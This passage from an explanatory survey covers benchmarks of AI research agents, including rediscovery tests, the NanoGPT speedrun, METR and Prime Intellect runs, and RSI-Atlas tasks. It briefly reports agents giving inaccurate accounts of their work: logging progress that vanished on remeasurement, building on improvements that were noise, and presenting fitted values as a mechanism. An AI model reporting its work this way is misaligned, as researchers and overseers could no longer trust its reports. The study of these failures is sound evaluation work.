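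Du and Chung worried that agents would drop hard problems for easy ones, so they added two safeguards. A supervisor agent holds the others to their research plans for at least 60 of a run's 300 rounds, and every 50 rounds each agent has to review its own work as if it were an outside expert.

They tested Station on three papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for oral presentation. Before running Station, they split each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 sub-discoveries. One paper shows that a neural network that learned to solve a box-pushing puzzle plans ahead. Its sub-discoveries include the findings that researchers can read future moves from the network's internal state, that the network extends its plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and that altering the internal state changes the plan.

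The agents got the paper's main question and the materials for experiments, but no web access. A sub-discovery counted only if the agents stated it in their final report and supported it with evidence. Du and Chung compared Station with two other systems. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, one agent delegates work to others. AI Scientist-v2 is an open-source system that follows a fixed sequence of research stages. Both had at least as much time for experiments as Station had on average.

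| Subject of the paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, range over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-solving network | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Simple structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How recurrent networks remember and forget | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station's 62.7% isn't directly comparable to the 46.7 on FIRE-Bench, because Du and Chung measured only recall. A report of 8,000 words was not penalized for false claims about matters outside the list. The comparison between the three systems is more informative, but it doesn't show why Station did better. Without the supervisor and the periodic reviews, Station still recovered 57.9% of the planning paper's sub-discoveries, far more than the other systems. Unlike the others, it also combined models from three companies.

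Station recovered first observations much more often than the findings that build on them. On the planning paper, it recovered nearly all the findings about reading future moves from the network's internal state, but did not find that the network plans in both directions. On the language-model paper, it recovered all the sub-discoveries about the basic structure but only 18.5% of those about using that structure to predict or generate text.

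Memory of the papers may have helped. The planning paper came out in April 2025, and some of the models have knowledge cutoffs as late as January 2026. Du and Chung point out, however, that the other systems, and the models when asked directly, failed to recover most of the findings. Chung co-wrote the planning paper, so someone who knew the answer helped write that task. The grading looks sound. One of the planning paper's authors graded six reports without knowing which system wrote each one, and agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 judgments.

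### Sound findings that the answer key leaves out

The birdsong agent lost precision for reporting that microphones matter, though that claim may be true. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthInsightBench*, see this as a general problem with tests built around a target paper. They argue that such a test "measures recovery rather than discovery", because builders who fix the answer in advance can hardly give credit for a well-supported claim that the paper never made.

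Wang and colleagues anticipated the problem and checked how often it arose by sorting the claims that didn't match the paper into four groups. Between 4.5% and 10.9% of these claims, depending on the agent, were plausible alternatives. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question, and a few stretched a finding too far. Grading against the paper's findings therefore probably lowered the scores of 2025 agents very little.

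This reply may not hold for better agents. Plausible alternatives made up more than 10% of the unmatched claims from the two highest-scoring agents, compared with 5% or less for the other two. The sorting also treats the paper as correct, so it counts an agent's claim as an error even when the claim correctly contradicts a mistaken paper.

Something close to this happened with one of two questions that Du and Chung gave Station without a target paper. The question was about subliminal learning, in which, for example, a model that prefers cats produces sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats too. The second model learns through a small set of added parameters, whose capacity the researchers can vary. Station's agents found that the preference passed on best at a medium capacity, and human researchers reported the same at around that time. Follow-up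 work then showed that the pattern disappears with enough data and a training speed tuned to each capacity. If a rediscovery task had been based on the first human paper, Station would have earned credit for this finding, while a more careful agent that tuned the training speed would have lost points.

*ResearchClawBench* answers the objection by treating the target paper as one human study of the problem, not the only correct answer, which is why its scale continues above 50. This works well when the task is to improve a number, because it is easy to see which result is better. It works less well for explanations, because every rubric item still comes from the target paper and the error analysis counts a different baseline or validation method as a mismatch. An agent that made a sound case in a different way could score on few items.

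Du and Chung accept that their test can miss important discoveries, but say that judging those would take experts, who may disagree. They asked one author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' research proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author rated three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. This suggests that the answer key left out little of value, although the author may favor the directions their own paper took.

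### Grading the evidence instead of the answer

Yang and colleagues try to score agents almost entirely without an answer key. They made 40 tasks from published studies in ten fields, and the agent gets only the data and a neutral research goal. A language model scores the agent's claims on 29 items. These cover whether a claim is traceable to the data, survives changes in the analysis, holds on other data, is new, and could be refuted by a future experiment, and whether the agent ran controls. The agent's two best claims provide up to 80 of the 100 points, and matching the original study adds at most 10.

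Four agents, all using the same model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), scored between 58.4 and 60.3. They earned about 80% of the marks for traceable evidence and 83% to 87% for novelty, but only 11% to 16% for controls and 9% to 14% for robustness. The high novelty marks are not very impressive on their own, because an agent can easily say something new about a dataset without checking whether it is true. In one chemistry task, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a physical effect but may come from how the software filled in values between measurements. An agent can only find out by trying another method, and the agents rarely ran such checks.

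FIRE-Bench's racial-bias task exposed the same weakness in different models. Yang and colleagues found this weakness without rewarding agents mainly for agreeing with a paper, so it is unlikely to be just a product of the answer key. But their scores come from one model of middling ability, a single run per task and a grader they have not yet compared with human experts. That comparison is especially important because the grader must judge whether evidence is convincing without a correct answer to check against. Human experts can do the grading instead, as they do in some tests on unpublished questions, but at a much higher cost.

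### Correct predictions without insight

Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern in *EurekaBench*, that a solution can be correct without helping anyone understand the problem. They worked with scientists to write 26 tasks in six fields. Each task begins with puzzling observations, such as how an Antarctic ice shelf deforms, and the agent can run experiments in a simulator or a similar environment. The agent then submits an explanation of the mechanism and a program that makes predictions from that explanation.

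The evaluators score the predictions on a held-out test. Two language models also answer yes-or-no questions, 306 in all, about what the explanation helps a scientist understand. One question for the ice shelf is whether the explanation accounts for ice behaving differently under compression and stretching.

GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4% on prediction, almost equal to the 48.8% for the best explanations human scientists have found so far. On insight it scored 29.4%, against 69.7% for the human explanations. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same prediction score as GPT-6 Astra but scored 42.4% on insight, so agents that predict equally well can also differ in insight. In a task about foraging, one agent adjusted the strength of connections between simulated neurons until the output matched the target, then presented the fitted values as the mechanism.

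The human lead on insight is probably exaggerated. Geng and colleagues took some of the questions from the same human research that serves as the comparison, and the agents had four hours per problem while the scientists had no such limit. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that EurekaBench also has the answer-key problem, because an agent gets no credit for an explanation they hadn't thought of. But they suspect the graders were too generous to the agents.

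Rediscovery tests are less open to this criticism than tests that score only a number, because they grade conclusions. Some of those conclusions are explanations, which Station had trouble recovering. In the task on recurrent networks, its agents often worked on improving memory performance, which had a clear measure. They recovered only 7.4% of the sub-discoveries about how nonlinear networks suddenly forget old information.

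Part of the difficulty may be knowing what to ask. On two problems, Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions at the start, and insight's contribution to its overall score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. One of those problems was about a planned fusion reactor. Without the questions, Fable's work on it was the best the project's fusion expert had reviewed, but the expert still judged it closer to a master's student's work than to a researcher's.

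## The NanoGPT speedrun: a ladder of human records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants publish their code and build each new record on the last, so the result is a series of dozens of improvements to one program. Benchmark builders can start an agent from any of these records and compare its progress with what people did next. Every record is scored by training time, so nobody has to judge whether two conclusions agree, as graders must in a rediscovery test.

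The model is a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text that it hasn't trained on. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors.

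According to the competition's page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), contestants may change almost anything except the training and testing text. Loss varies by chance between training runs, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes. Some improvements were tiny, such as halving a single setting. Others came from new software. Record 12 cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 by using FlexAttention, a newly released library. Record 3 introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of text). Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, so at least some of what people learn from the speedrun is useful elsewhere.

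The record barely moved in early 2025, and some observers thought the competition was finished. It then fell from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds between July and October, according to *How the nanogpt speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 there had been 77 records, and the time was about 1 minute 26 seconds, 31 times as fast as the first entry.

METR (2026) classified all 77 records by where their main idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. An agent could therefore match most of the human progress without inventing anything, if it knew the literature well and could get other people's ideas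 to work.

### Nineteen tasks from consecutive records

Zhao, Magka and colleagues, most of them at Meta, turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). For each pair of consecutive records, the agent gets the older training script and has to produce a faster one. They left out one pair because the whole improvement came from a software upgrade.

The agent can also get a hint about what the human contestants changed. There are three levels:

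- Level 1 is pseudocode, an outline of the change written almost like a program.
- Level 2 is a description in ordinary prose.
- Level 3 is a short imitation of a scientific paper, with background, method and results.

A language model drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. With a hint, the task tests reproduction, but it is easier than PaperBench because the agent starts from working code. Without one, the agent has to find its own way to make training faster.

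The score is the fraction of speedup recovered:

fraction of speedup recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

The score is the share of the gap in training time that the agent closes. One task, for example, is based on Muon, which cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An agent that gets the time down to 28.8 minutes has recovered (31.4 − 28.8) ÷ (31.4 − 24.9) = 2.6 ÷ 6.5, or 40% of the speedup. If its changes slow training to 33 minutes, it scores (31.4 − 33) ÷ 6.5, or about −25%.

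Because the score is a share of the gap, small differences in training time change it a lot when the gap is narrow. The gap on the last task is only 3.5 seconds, so an agent that made training 3.5 seconds slower would score −100%. Zhao and colleagues reran every human record on their own machines, which at least removes hardware differences from the comparison.

### What the agents of early 2025 recovered

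Zhao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with five search methods. The simplest method makes many separate attempts from the original script and keeps the fastest. The other four build on the best attempts so far, and two of these also try to repair scripts that crashed. With six combinations of hints (including none) and three repetitions, this came to 6,840 runs, averaging about ten hours each.

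Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The best agent with hints, which used o3-mini, recovered 40% to 43% with pseudocode, depending on the search method, and 46% with all three hints and the most elaborate search.

The type of hint made a large difference. With only the prose description, o3-mini recovered 16% to 26%, and with only the imitation paper, 12% to 25%. Because all three hints describe the same change, much of the difficulty must have been in turning an idea into working code. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and broke the script, but it recovered 41% with all three hints.

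More information didn't always help. FlexAttention came out in August 2024, possibly too late for R1 and o3-mini to have learned about it in training, and both did badly on the record that used it. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models an introduction to the library with examples, their scores fell slightly, from 9% to 7% for R1 and from 10% to 6% for o3-mini.

These results are now out of date, and a high score from a current model would be hard to interpret. Every record in the benchmark was set in January 2025 or earlier, so newer models have probably trained on the answers. Zhao and colleagues recognised this risk but thought memorisation mattered little as long as the agents failed to match the records.

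Prior knowledge of the records clearly matters for later models. METR (2026) started agents from record 12 and found that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements", beginning with the idea behind record 14. GPT-5.5 didn't mention any earlier records, but several of its changes closely resembled them. METR discarded these runs as evidence and started again from a record too recent for most of the models to know.

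### Building on the agent's own code

In each of the 19 tasks, the agent starts from a script that people wrote, so even if it fails to get Muon working, it receives a correct version in the next task. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran a cumulative test, in which the agent had to start each task from the code it had produced in the previous one. They used o3-mini with all three hints and the best search method, and averaged the results of three runs.

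The agent recovered about 60% of the first improvement, which had cut the human record from 45 minutes to 31.4. It then had to add Muon to its own script and recovered only about 20% of that speedup, compared with about 60% when it started from the human script. On the task after that, it recovered none of the speedup.

One likely reason is that each hint describes the difference between two human scripts, so the instructions no longer fit once the agent's script has diverged from the human one. The task on which the agent recovered nothing consisted of improvements to Muon, which help little if the agent's version of Muon doesn't work properly. Mistakes also accumulate, because slow or unstable code stays in the script until the agent notices it.

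Starting every task from the human record hides this problem. The average over 19 separate tasks measures how well an agent can add one improvement to good code, but a researcher working alone has to build on their own earlier work, including its mistakes. An agent could score well on the average and still make little progress over a month of working alone. The speedrun is well suited to testing this because each record builds directly on the one before. In most fields, benchmark builders have to assemble such a chain from citations, as RSI-Atlas does.

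However, the test covered only one agent and three steps, and newer agents have kept improving their own code for days at a time.

### AI systems on the record list

The speedrun is still open, so AI systems can also try to set records. As of April 2026, the official list credited four records to AI agents, each together with a human contributor. The agents were Hiverge (record 32), Locus (60), Aster (69) and Station (72). Station is the multi-agent system that Du and Chung also used in their rediscovery tests.

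The gains were small. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) reports 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for Aster. Aster cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 in eight rounds of changing the program and timing the result. It improved the kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on the graphics processors, so that they load data from memory more efficiently and avoid repeating some calculations. These changes make each training step faster without changing how the model learns.

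Station changed the training schedule. It also found that the compiled program had not been applying one of its settings, a bug that human contestants had missed for months.

METR graded every record on how non-obvious its idea was and put none of the four AI entries in the top two of its four levels. But many recent human records are equally modest, and METR points out that four entries are too few to show a difference. The AI records show that AI systems can improve a program that dozens of people have already optimised, but it is not known how many attempts failed, how much computing the systems used or how closely people directed them.

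The fastest time found for the main competition also came from an AI system. Wang (2026) reported in June that a system from the company Recursive had cut the record by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. The original time was 45 minutes, about 35 times as long.

### What an agent achieves for $10,000

METR's second set of runs provides some information missing from the record list. In July 2026, METR reported on six agents that started from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model use and computing over five days. METR then reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

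Two of the six agents, based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, logged progress that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest real improvement, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none could name any, so the agents probably found the improvements themselves.

To compare these gains with human work, METR estimated how much labour the human records had taken. It interviewed two leading contestants, who said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. It also had a language model estimate the work behind every record. From these sources, METR estimated that each 1% of improvement took about 16 hours of labour, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

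METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human below that budget and less above it. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Past that point the agents kept spending but found little more, whereas people continued to improve the record at a fairly steady rate.

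The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would drop to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. METR also thinks its harness was wasteful. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had constant access to 32 graphics processors. The human contestants mostly worked with a single processor, and one contestant told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. But METR doesn't expect a cheaper harness to make the largest improvement much larger.

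METR also asked the competition's maintainer to review the changes made by the two best agents. He would have accepted about 70% of them, but those accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds text to the processors, which the agent arrived at by measuring where time was spent. He rejected a change that stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, because it depended too much on that exact target. Most of the rest was, in his words, "mostly fiddling with knobs", and less likely to help with other models.

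### The optimizer track

A separate track of the competition counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster kernels don't help. Contestants may change the optimizer, training schedule, initial weights and some other settings.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, published by the company Prime Intellect in May 2026, reported that two agents had beaten the human record on this track after about 10,000 training runs. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. By August a new entry had reached 2,600 steps, and Prime Intellect used it as the human record in a larger experiment.

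That experiment, described in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, consisted of 153 runs with 18 models. The agents started from a standard training script that needs 3,290 steps. They knew a better method existed but had no internet access. The table lists some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed | Length of run (days) |
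|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Fable 5's run was by far the longest of these, but it was also ahead after the first day, at 3,010 steps. Prime Intellect generally started at least three runs of each model and continued only the most promising, so the table shows close to each model's best performance rather than its average. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, about 8% of the gap. Fable 5's lead is much larger than that, but the difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could easily be luck.

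These agents built on their own code throughout, as o3-mini had to in the cumulative test. Fable 5 cut another 284 steps after its first day. The two experiments aren't directly comparable because Fable 5 had no hints to follow, but a current agent can make progress for more than a week without a new starting point from a human.

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. The techniques that worked all resembled published methods, and most models found similar techniques. The company couldn't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or something about the speedrun.

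The starting point probably explains much of the difference between an agent that closes 82% of a gap and one that improves a record by 1.5%. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record, when known methods could still bring large gains. METR's started at a recent record, after contestants had used up most of the known methods. On another benchmark, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, agents had about 2.7 days and no internet access, and according to Prime Intellect, they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

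### Mistaking noise for progress

Each training run depends on random choices, such as the model's initial weights, so the same program gives a slightly different loss every time. If an agent tries 20 changes that have no effect, and the noise is normally distributed, the best result will on average look about 1.9 standard deviations better than the original program. An agent that keeps its best result will therefore appear to make steady progress, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did in METR's logs.

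Prime Intellect guarded against this by accepting a record only if the average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859, slightly under the official target. A program that merely matched the target would have about one chance in a thousand of passing. The agents still had to decide which ideas to test with eight runs.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines how well agents make such decisions, using the logs of 119 existing runs, including eight of Prime Intellect's on the speedrun. A language model picks out from each log what the agent believed, what it tested and how it interpreted the result. The model has to quote the log each time, and a program rejects any quotation that doesn't match exactly. The program then links the agent's statements to the experiments that tested them. The method ignores the run's final score, so it can assess how an agent works even when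 nobody knows the right answer.

The speedrun logs contain the measured result of 310 experiments, so Shi and colleagues could compare the agents' verdicts with what had actually happened:

| Agent's verdict on the experiment | Truly beat the run's best so far | A later experiment built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 91% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 33% |

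Experiments the agents called improvements were far more likely to be real improvements than those they rejected. But most of the claimed improvements were false, and the agents built on nearly all of them. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that wasn't real. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, since rerunning the same program changed the loss by more than most of the agents' changes did. InnovationEval, which asks agents to invent a training method, also found that agents mistook noise for progress.

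The 16% figure may somewhat understate how well the agents did. An experiment had to beat the best result of the run so far, so a change that improved only on an older version of the program didn't count. Building on an uncertain result can also be reasonable if the agent checks it later. Prime Intellect noticed that weaker models often discarded small gains because a single test was inconclusive, while stronger models kept them and tested them again. After adopting a change, the stronger models also removed earlier ones one at a time to see whether they still helped.

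Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it for itself. In 42 runs the agent also found that repeating a training run with the same random choices still changes the loss, but by much less. It could then compare two programs with those choices held fixed and detect smaller differences without extra compute. The runs in which agents measured the noise were concentrated among the best results.

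Shi and colleagues also looked at what successful runs had in common across three benchmarks: the speedrun, a chip-design test and a test of fine-tuning small language models. The number of steps an agent took was unrelated to its result, but on nine of ten tasks the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. On the speedrun, 72% of the total gain came from first attempts at an idea rather than from repeated tuning of old ones.

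Better models might have more ideas and also score higher for other reasons, so Shi and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the same model on the same task. In 11 of 16 pairs, the higher-scoring run had tried more new ideas late on. If late new ideas had no connection to score, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in ten.

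## RSI-Atlas: tasks made from chains of papers

The NanoGPT speedrun produced a chain of improvements because contestants built openly on one another's code. Most fields have no such record, but their papers cite one another. *RSI-Atlas* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a November report by researchers from the company Gradient and several universities, uses those citations to make tasks. When a later paper cites an earlier one, tests on the same benchmark and names a limitation of the earlier method, the earlier method can serve as the starting point and the later one as a hidden reference. The agent is told the limitation but not how the later paper addressed it.

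RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems find better AI methods and each round of research builds on the last. An undetected error in one round therefore carries over into later ones. To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues want a unit of progress that is reliable enough to build on, which they call a verified research step. It is an improvement over a specific earlier method, made under a frozen protocol and confirmed by running the agent's code instead of reading its report. So far they have tested only single steps, not the loop.

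### Finding chains in the literature

The team's map of the literature, the Paper Atlas, covers 7,317 papers from 28 venues, mostly machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. All the papers have public code. Two language models read most of them and recorded the tasks, datasets and metrics each paper used, with a page number and a quotation for every entry.

A program then linked papers on the same task in the same setting if they shared at least one family of datasets. The strength of a link is the number of datasets that both papers use, divided by the geometric mean of their totals. If one paper uses four datasets, another uses nine, and they have three in common, the strength is 3 ÷ √(4 × 9) = 0.5. A standard clustering algorithm used these links to sort 4,959 of the papers into 630 clusters, with a median of four papers each. The team traced 1,236 citation chains within the clusters,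 and no two chains share a paper.

It is hard to say how many good tasks these chains contain, because a paper may cite another as background without improving on it. *LINEAGE* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of literature search, uses a stricter rule that requires the later paper to have compared itself with the earlier one in an experiment. Xiao and colleagues couldn't apply that rule to the whole Atlas, because they had matched only 9.7% of the recorded comparisons to a source paper. Someone therefore still has to check each of the 1,236 chains against the papers before drawing tasks from it.

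### From a citation to a task

The task builder first looks in the later paper for a limitation of the old method that an experiment could reveal. For the imaginary birdsong paper, "recognisers lose accuracy in rain and wind" would be specific enough, but a remark that the old method "leaves room for improvement" would be too vague.

Next, the starting method has to run. For one chain of eleven image-recognition models, the builders fixed the versions of 117 software packages and put every model through a short training run that included saving progress and resuming.

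The builder then freezes the protocol, including the initial weights, the random seeds and the rules for failed runs. Trial runs before release should show whether the limitation appears under these conditions, whether the reference method fits the budget, and how much results vary by chance. If the limitation doesn't appear, the builder has to revise the task, turn it into a test of the claim, or drop it.

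A frozen protocol constrains the evaluators too. In the pilot, they scored one submission zero because the agent had departed from its registered plan. They later reversed the decision because they had introduced the rule penalizing such departures only after the runs.

Each task has a public package and a private one. The public package contains the limitation, the starting code, the data and the budget, and the builders check it for hints such as the later paper's title or the name of its method. The private package contains the reference, the test answers and the scoring program. An evaluator runs the submitted code, and results the agent reports don't count. If the team has to repair the code, it labels the result "assisted" and keeps the original failure on record.

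Running the code revealed at least one failure that the agent had missed. Claude Opus 5 wrote a fast routine for part of an image model called Swin, with a self-check that would switch back to the original code if the routine gave wrong answers. The self-check had a bug and failed every time, so the fast routine never ran and the submission gave correct results at exactly the old speed.

The same pair of papers can support three kinds of task:

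| Mode | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The earlier method and its limitation | An improvement by any method |
| Reproduction | The later method | The later paper's result |
| Claim verification | The claim that the earlier method has this limitation | Showing when the claim holds, or that it doesn't |

In research mode, an agent neither gains nor loses points for how closely its work resembles the hidden paper. In claim verification, unlike in most reproduction benchmarks, an agent can succeed by showing that a published claim is wrong.

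### Twenty tasks and two agents

The pilot used six chains of six to eleven papers each. They cover density estimation (learning how probable different data are), learning from graphs, dividing videos into actions, compressing language models, learning from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and image recognition. The team chose these chains before it made the current Atlas, so the pilot tests the procedure for making tasks, but not whether the Atlas is a good source of them.

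There were 20 tasks, 17 in research mode and three in claim-verification mode. The claim-verification tasks also asked the agent to reduce the cost named in the claim, and for those three the results below count only that reduction. The agents were Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and each had one scored result per task.

On the density and graph chains, the agents could run a limited number of experiments. On the other four, they had to write code without running it, and saw at most an error message if it crashed. Few researchers would submit an untested method, so failures on those four chains may be weak evidence of what the same agents could do with ordinary tools.

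The references are uneven too. Only ten tasks use a later paper on the chain as the reference, as originally intended. Four use the starting method itself or a fuller version of it, three use a program or model that the builders prepared, and three have no reference.

GPT-6 Astra improved on the starting point in 12 of the 20 tasks. Opus 5 did so in 10, and in two more after the team repaired its code. An improvement counted only if it exceeded a threshold, by default 1% of the starting value.

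The two agents often got very different results on the same task. With only 40 labelled images, Opus 5 reached 76% accuracy and GPT-6 Astra 34%. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) reported a variation of 3.35 percentage points when its method was tested on different sets of 40 labelled images. Variation of that size wouldn't explain a difference of 42 points, but a new, untested method may be much less stable, and neither agent had a second run.

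### Cheaper methods and better methods

Nine of the tasks were to find a method that used less time, less memory or fewer parameters without a significant loss of quality. On these, 16 of the 18 submissions were improvements, two of them after repairs. The other eleven tasks were to find a better method. Two of those can't be compared fairly because their starting values come from a different protocol. On the remaining nine, 8 of the 18 submissions were improvements.

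Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, comparing a more efficient method's output with the original's is usually enough to show whether it is correct, while a method meant to give better results has to be tested in noisy training runs. Second, nobody had optimised the starting programs for the resource in question. One task was to find the 50 nearest neighbours of each of 50,000 points, which the starting program did on an ordinary processor in nearly ten seconds. Both agents moved the search to a graphics processor and got exactly the same answer. GPT-6 Astra's version ran 8 times as fast as the starting program, and Opus 5's ran 95 times as fast. This is useful but familiar engineering, so success at it is weak evidence that an agent can find new methods.

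On tasks that asked for a better method, submissions improved on the starting point much more often when the known improvement was large. Of the 8 submissions on tasks where the reference was more than 10% better than the starting point, 7 improved, compared with none of the 6 on tasks where a later paper was less than 4% better. The other four submissions were on tasks whose reference was the starting method, and one of them improved.

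The default 1% threshold for improvement is a small part of why none of the six submissions counted as improved. In one of the three tasks, the reference was only 0.3% better than the starting point, so even matching it wouldn't have counted. In another, GPT-6 Astra closed more than half the gap between the starting point and the reference but still didn't meet the threshold. The other five submissions ended up worse than the starting point, so a lower threshold would only change the result to 1 of 6.

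The evidence for this pattern comes from seven tasks. At least one agent improved on each of the four tasks with a large gap, and neither agent improved on any of the three with a small gap. If the size of the gap made no difference, a split this clean in this direction would happen by chance one time in 35. That is suggestive, but the team did not record a prediction before the runs, and the tasks differ in many other ways. Xiao and colleagues plan to test the pattern on tasks fixed in advance, with several runs per agent.

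Small steps are also hard to confirm when they happen. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) examined the common case where a new method scores one or two percentage points higher over a few training runs. With three runs, such a gain never passed the paper's cautious statistical test, though it was often significant under standard tests. Most of the pilot's language-model results come from a single run.

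### Calculating the share of the gap closed

In the density-estimation tasks, for example, the models are normalising flows, which learn a reversible transformation between a simple probability distribution and the distribution of the data. The data are sets of 43 measurements from MiniBooNE, a particle-physics experiment. The score is the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. As with the loss in the speedrun, lower scores are better.

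The starting model in the "coupling" task splits each set of measurements in two. It leaves one part alone and uses it to decide how to transform the other, by multiplying and adding. The reference comes from Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *Invertible Generative Modeling using Linear Rational Splines*, who replaced the multiplying and adding with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined pieces. The starting model scored 25.297, the reference 17.442 and Opus 5 18.499, so Opus 5's share of the gap is

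(25.297 − 18.499) ÷ (25.297 − 17.442) = 6.798 ÷ 7.855 = 0.87

GPT-6 Astra scored 25.163, for a share of 0.134 ÷ 7.855 = 0.02.

In the "capacity" task, which asked for a more flexible transformation, the starting model scored 20.771 and the reference scored 18.526, an improvement of 2.245. GPT-6 Astra scored 16.111 and Opus 5 scored 16.681, improvements of 4.660 and 4.090. Their shares are 4.660 ÷ 2.245 = 2.08 and 4.090 ÷ 2.245 = 1.82, so each improved on the starting model by about twice as much as the reference did.

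The ratio breaks down in a task about pruning, which means removing weights from a language model to make it smaller. The starting method, Wanda, removes weights that are small and receive weak signals. With 60% of the weights gone, the model's perplexity was 10.705. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The reference, a method called DSnoT, brought it down to 10.678. GPT-6 Astra's method raised it to 11.737, and its share is

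(10.705 − 11.737) ÷ (10.705 − 10.678) = −1.032 ÷ 0.027 = −38

By the same calculation, Opus 5's share is −63. These numbers sound catastrophic, but the agents made perplexity 10% and 16% worse.

| Task | Starting point | Reference | GPT-6 Astra's share | Opus 5's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimation: coupling | 25.297 | 17.442 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Density estimation: capacity | 20.771 | 18.526 | 2.08 | 1.82 |
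| Image recognition with 40 labels | 23.88% | 92.99% | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Dividing videos into actions (third task) | 83.81 | 84.81 | 0.56 | −1.41 |
| Pruning | 10.705 | 10.678 | −38 | −63 |
| Compression by SVD-LLM | 7.892 | 7.892 | undefined | undefined |

In the last row, the reference is the starting method, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score, even though Opus 5 lowered perplexity from 7.892 to 7.424. Any average of the other rows would depend almost entirely on the pruning task.

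In their detailed scores, Xiao and colleagues limit this ratio to between 0 and 1. This prevents absurd values, but it also gives an agent no extra credit for beating the reference. Scale AI's solution, described in *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), is to measure how much of the gap between the starting score and the best theoretically possible score an agent closes. If the starting program solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, the share is (74 − 11) ÷ (100 − 11) = 71%. A small published improvement can't distort this score. Each model gets three attempts per task, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average of 29.7%. But a perfect score may be impossible, so it is hard to tell from that figure whether a good human researcher would have done better.

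### Better results with wrong explanations

Opus 5 closed 87% of the gap in the coupling task with a model that used splines. In an ablation, it replaced the splines with the old multiplying and adding, and that version did better, so the splines didn't cause the improvement. The model's size may have helped instead, since it had 1.1 million parameters, about ten times as many as the reference.

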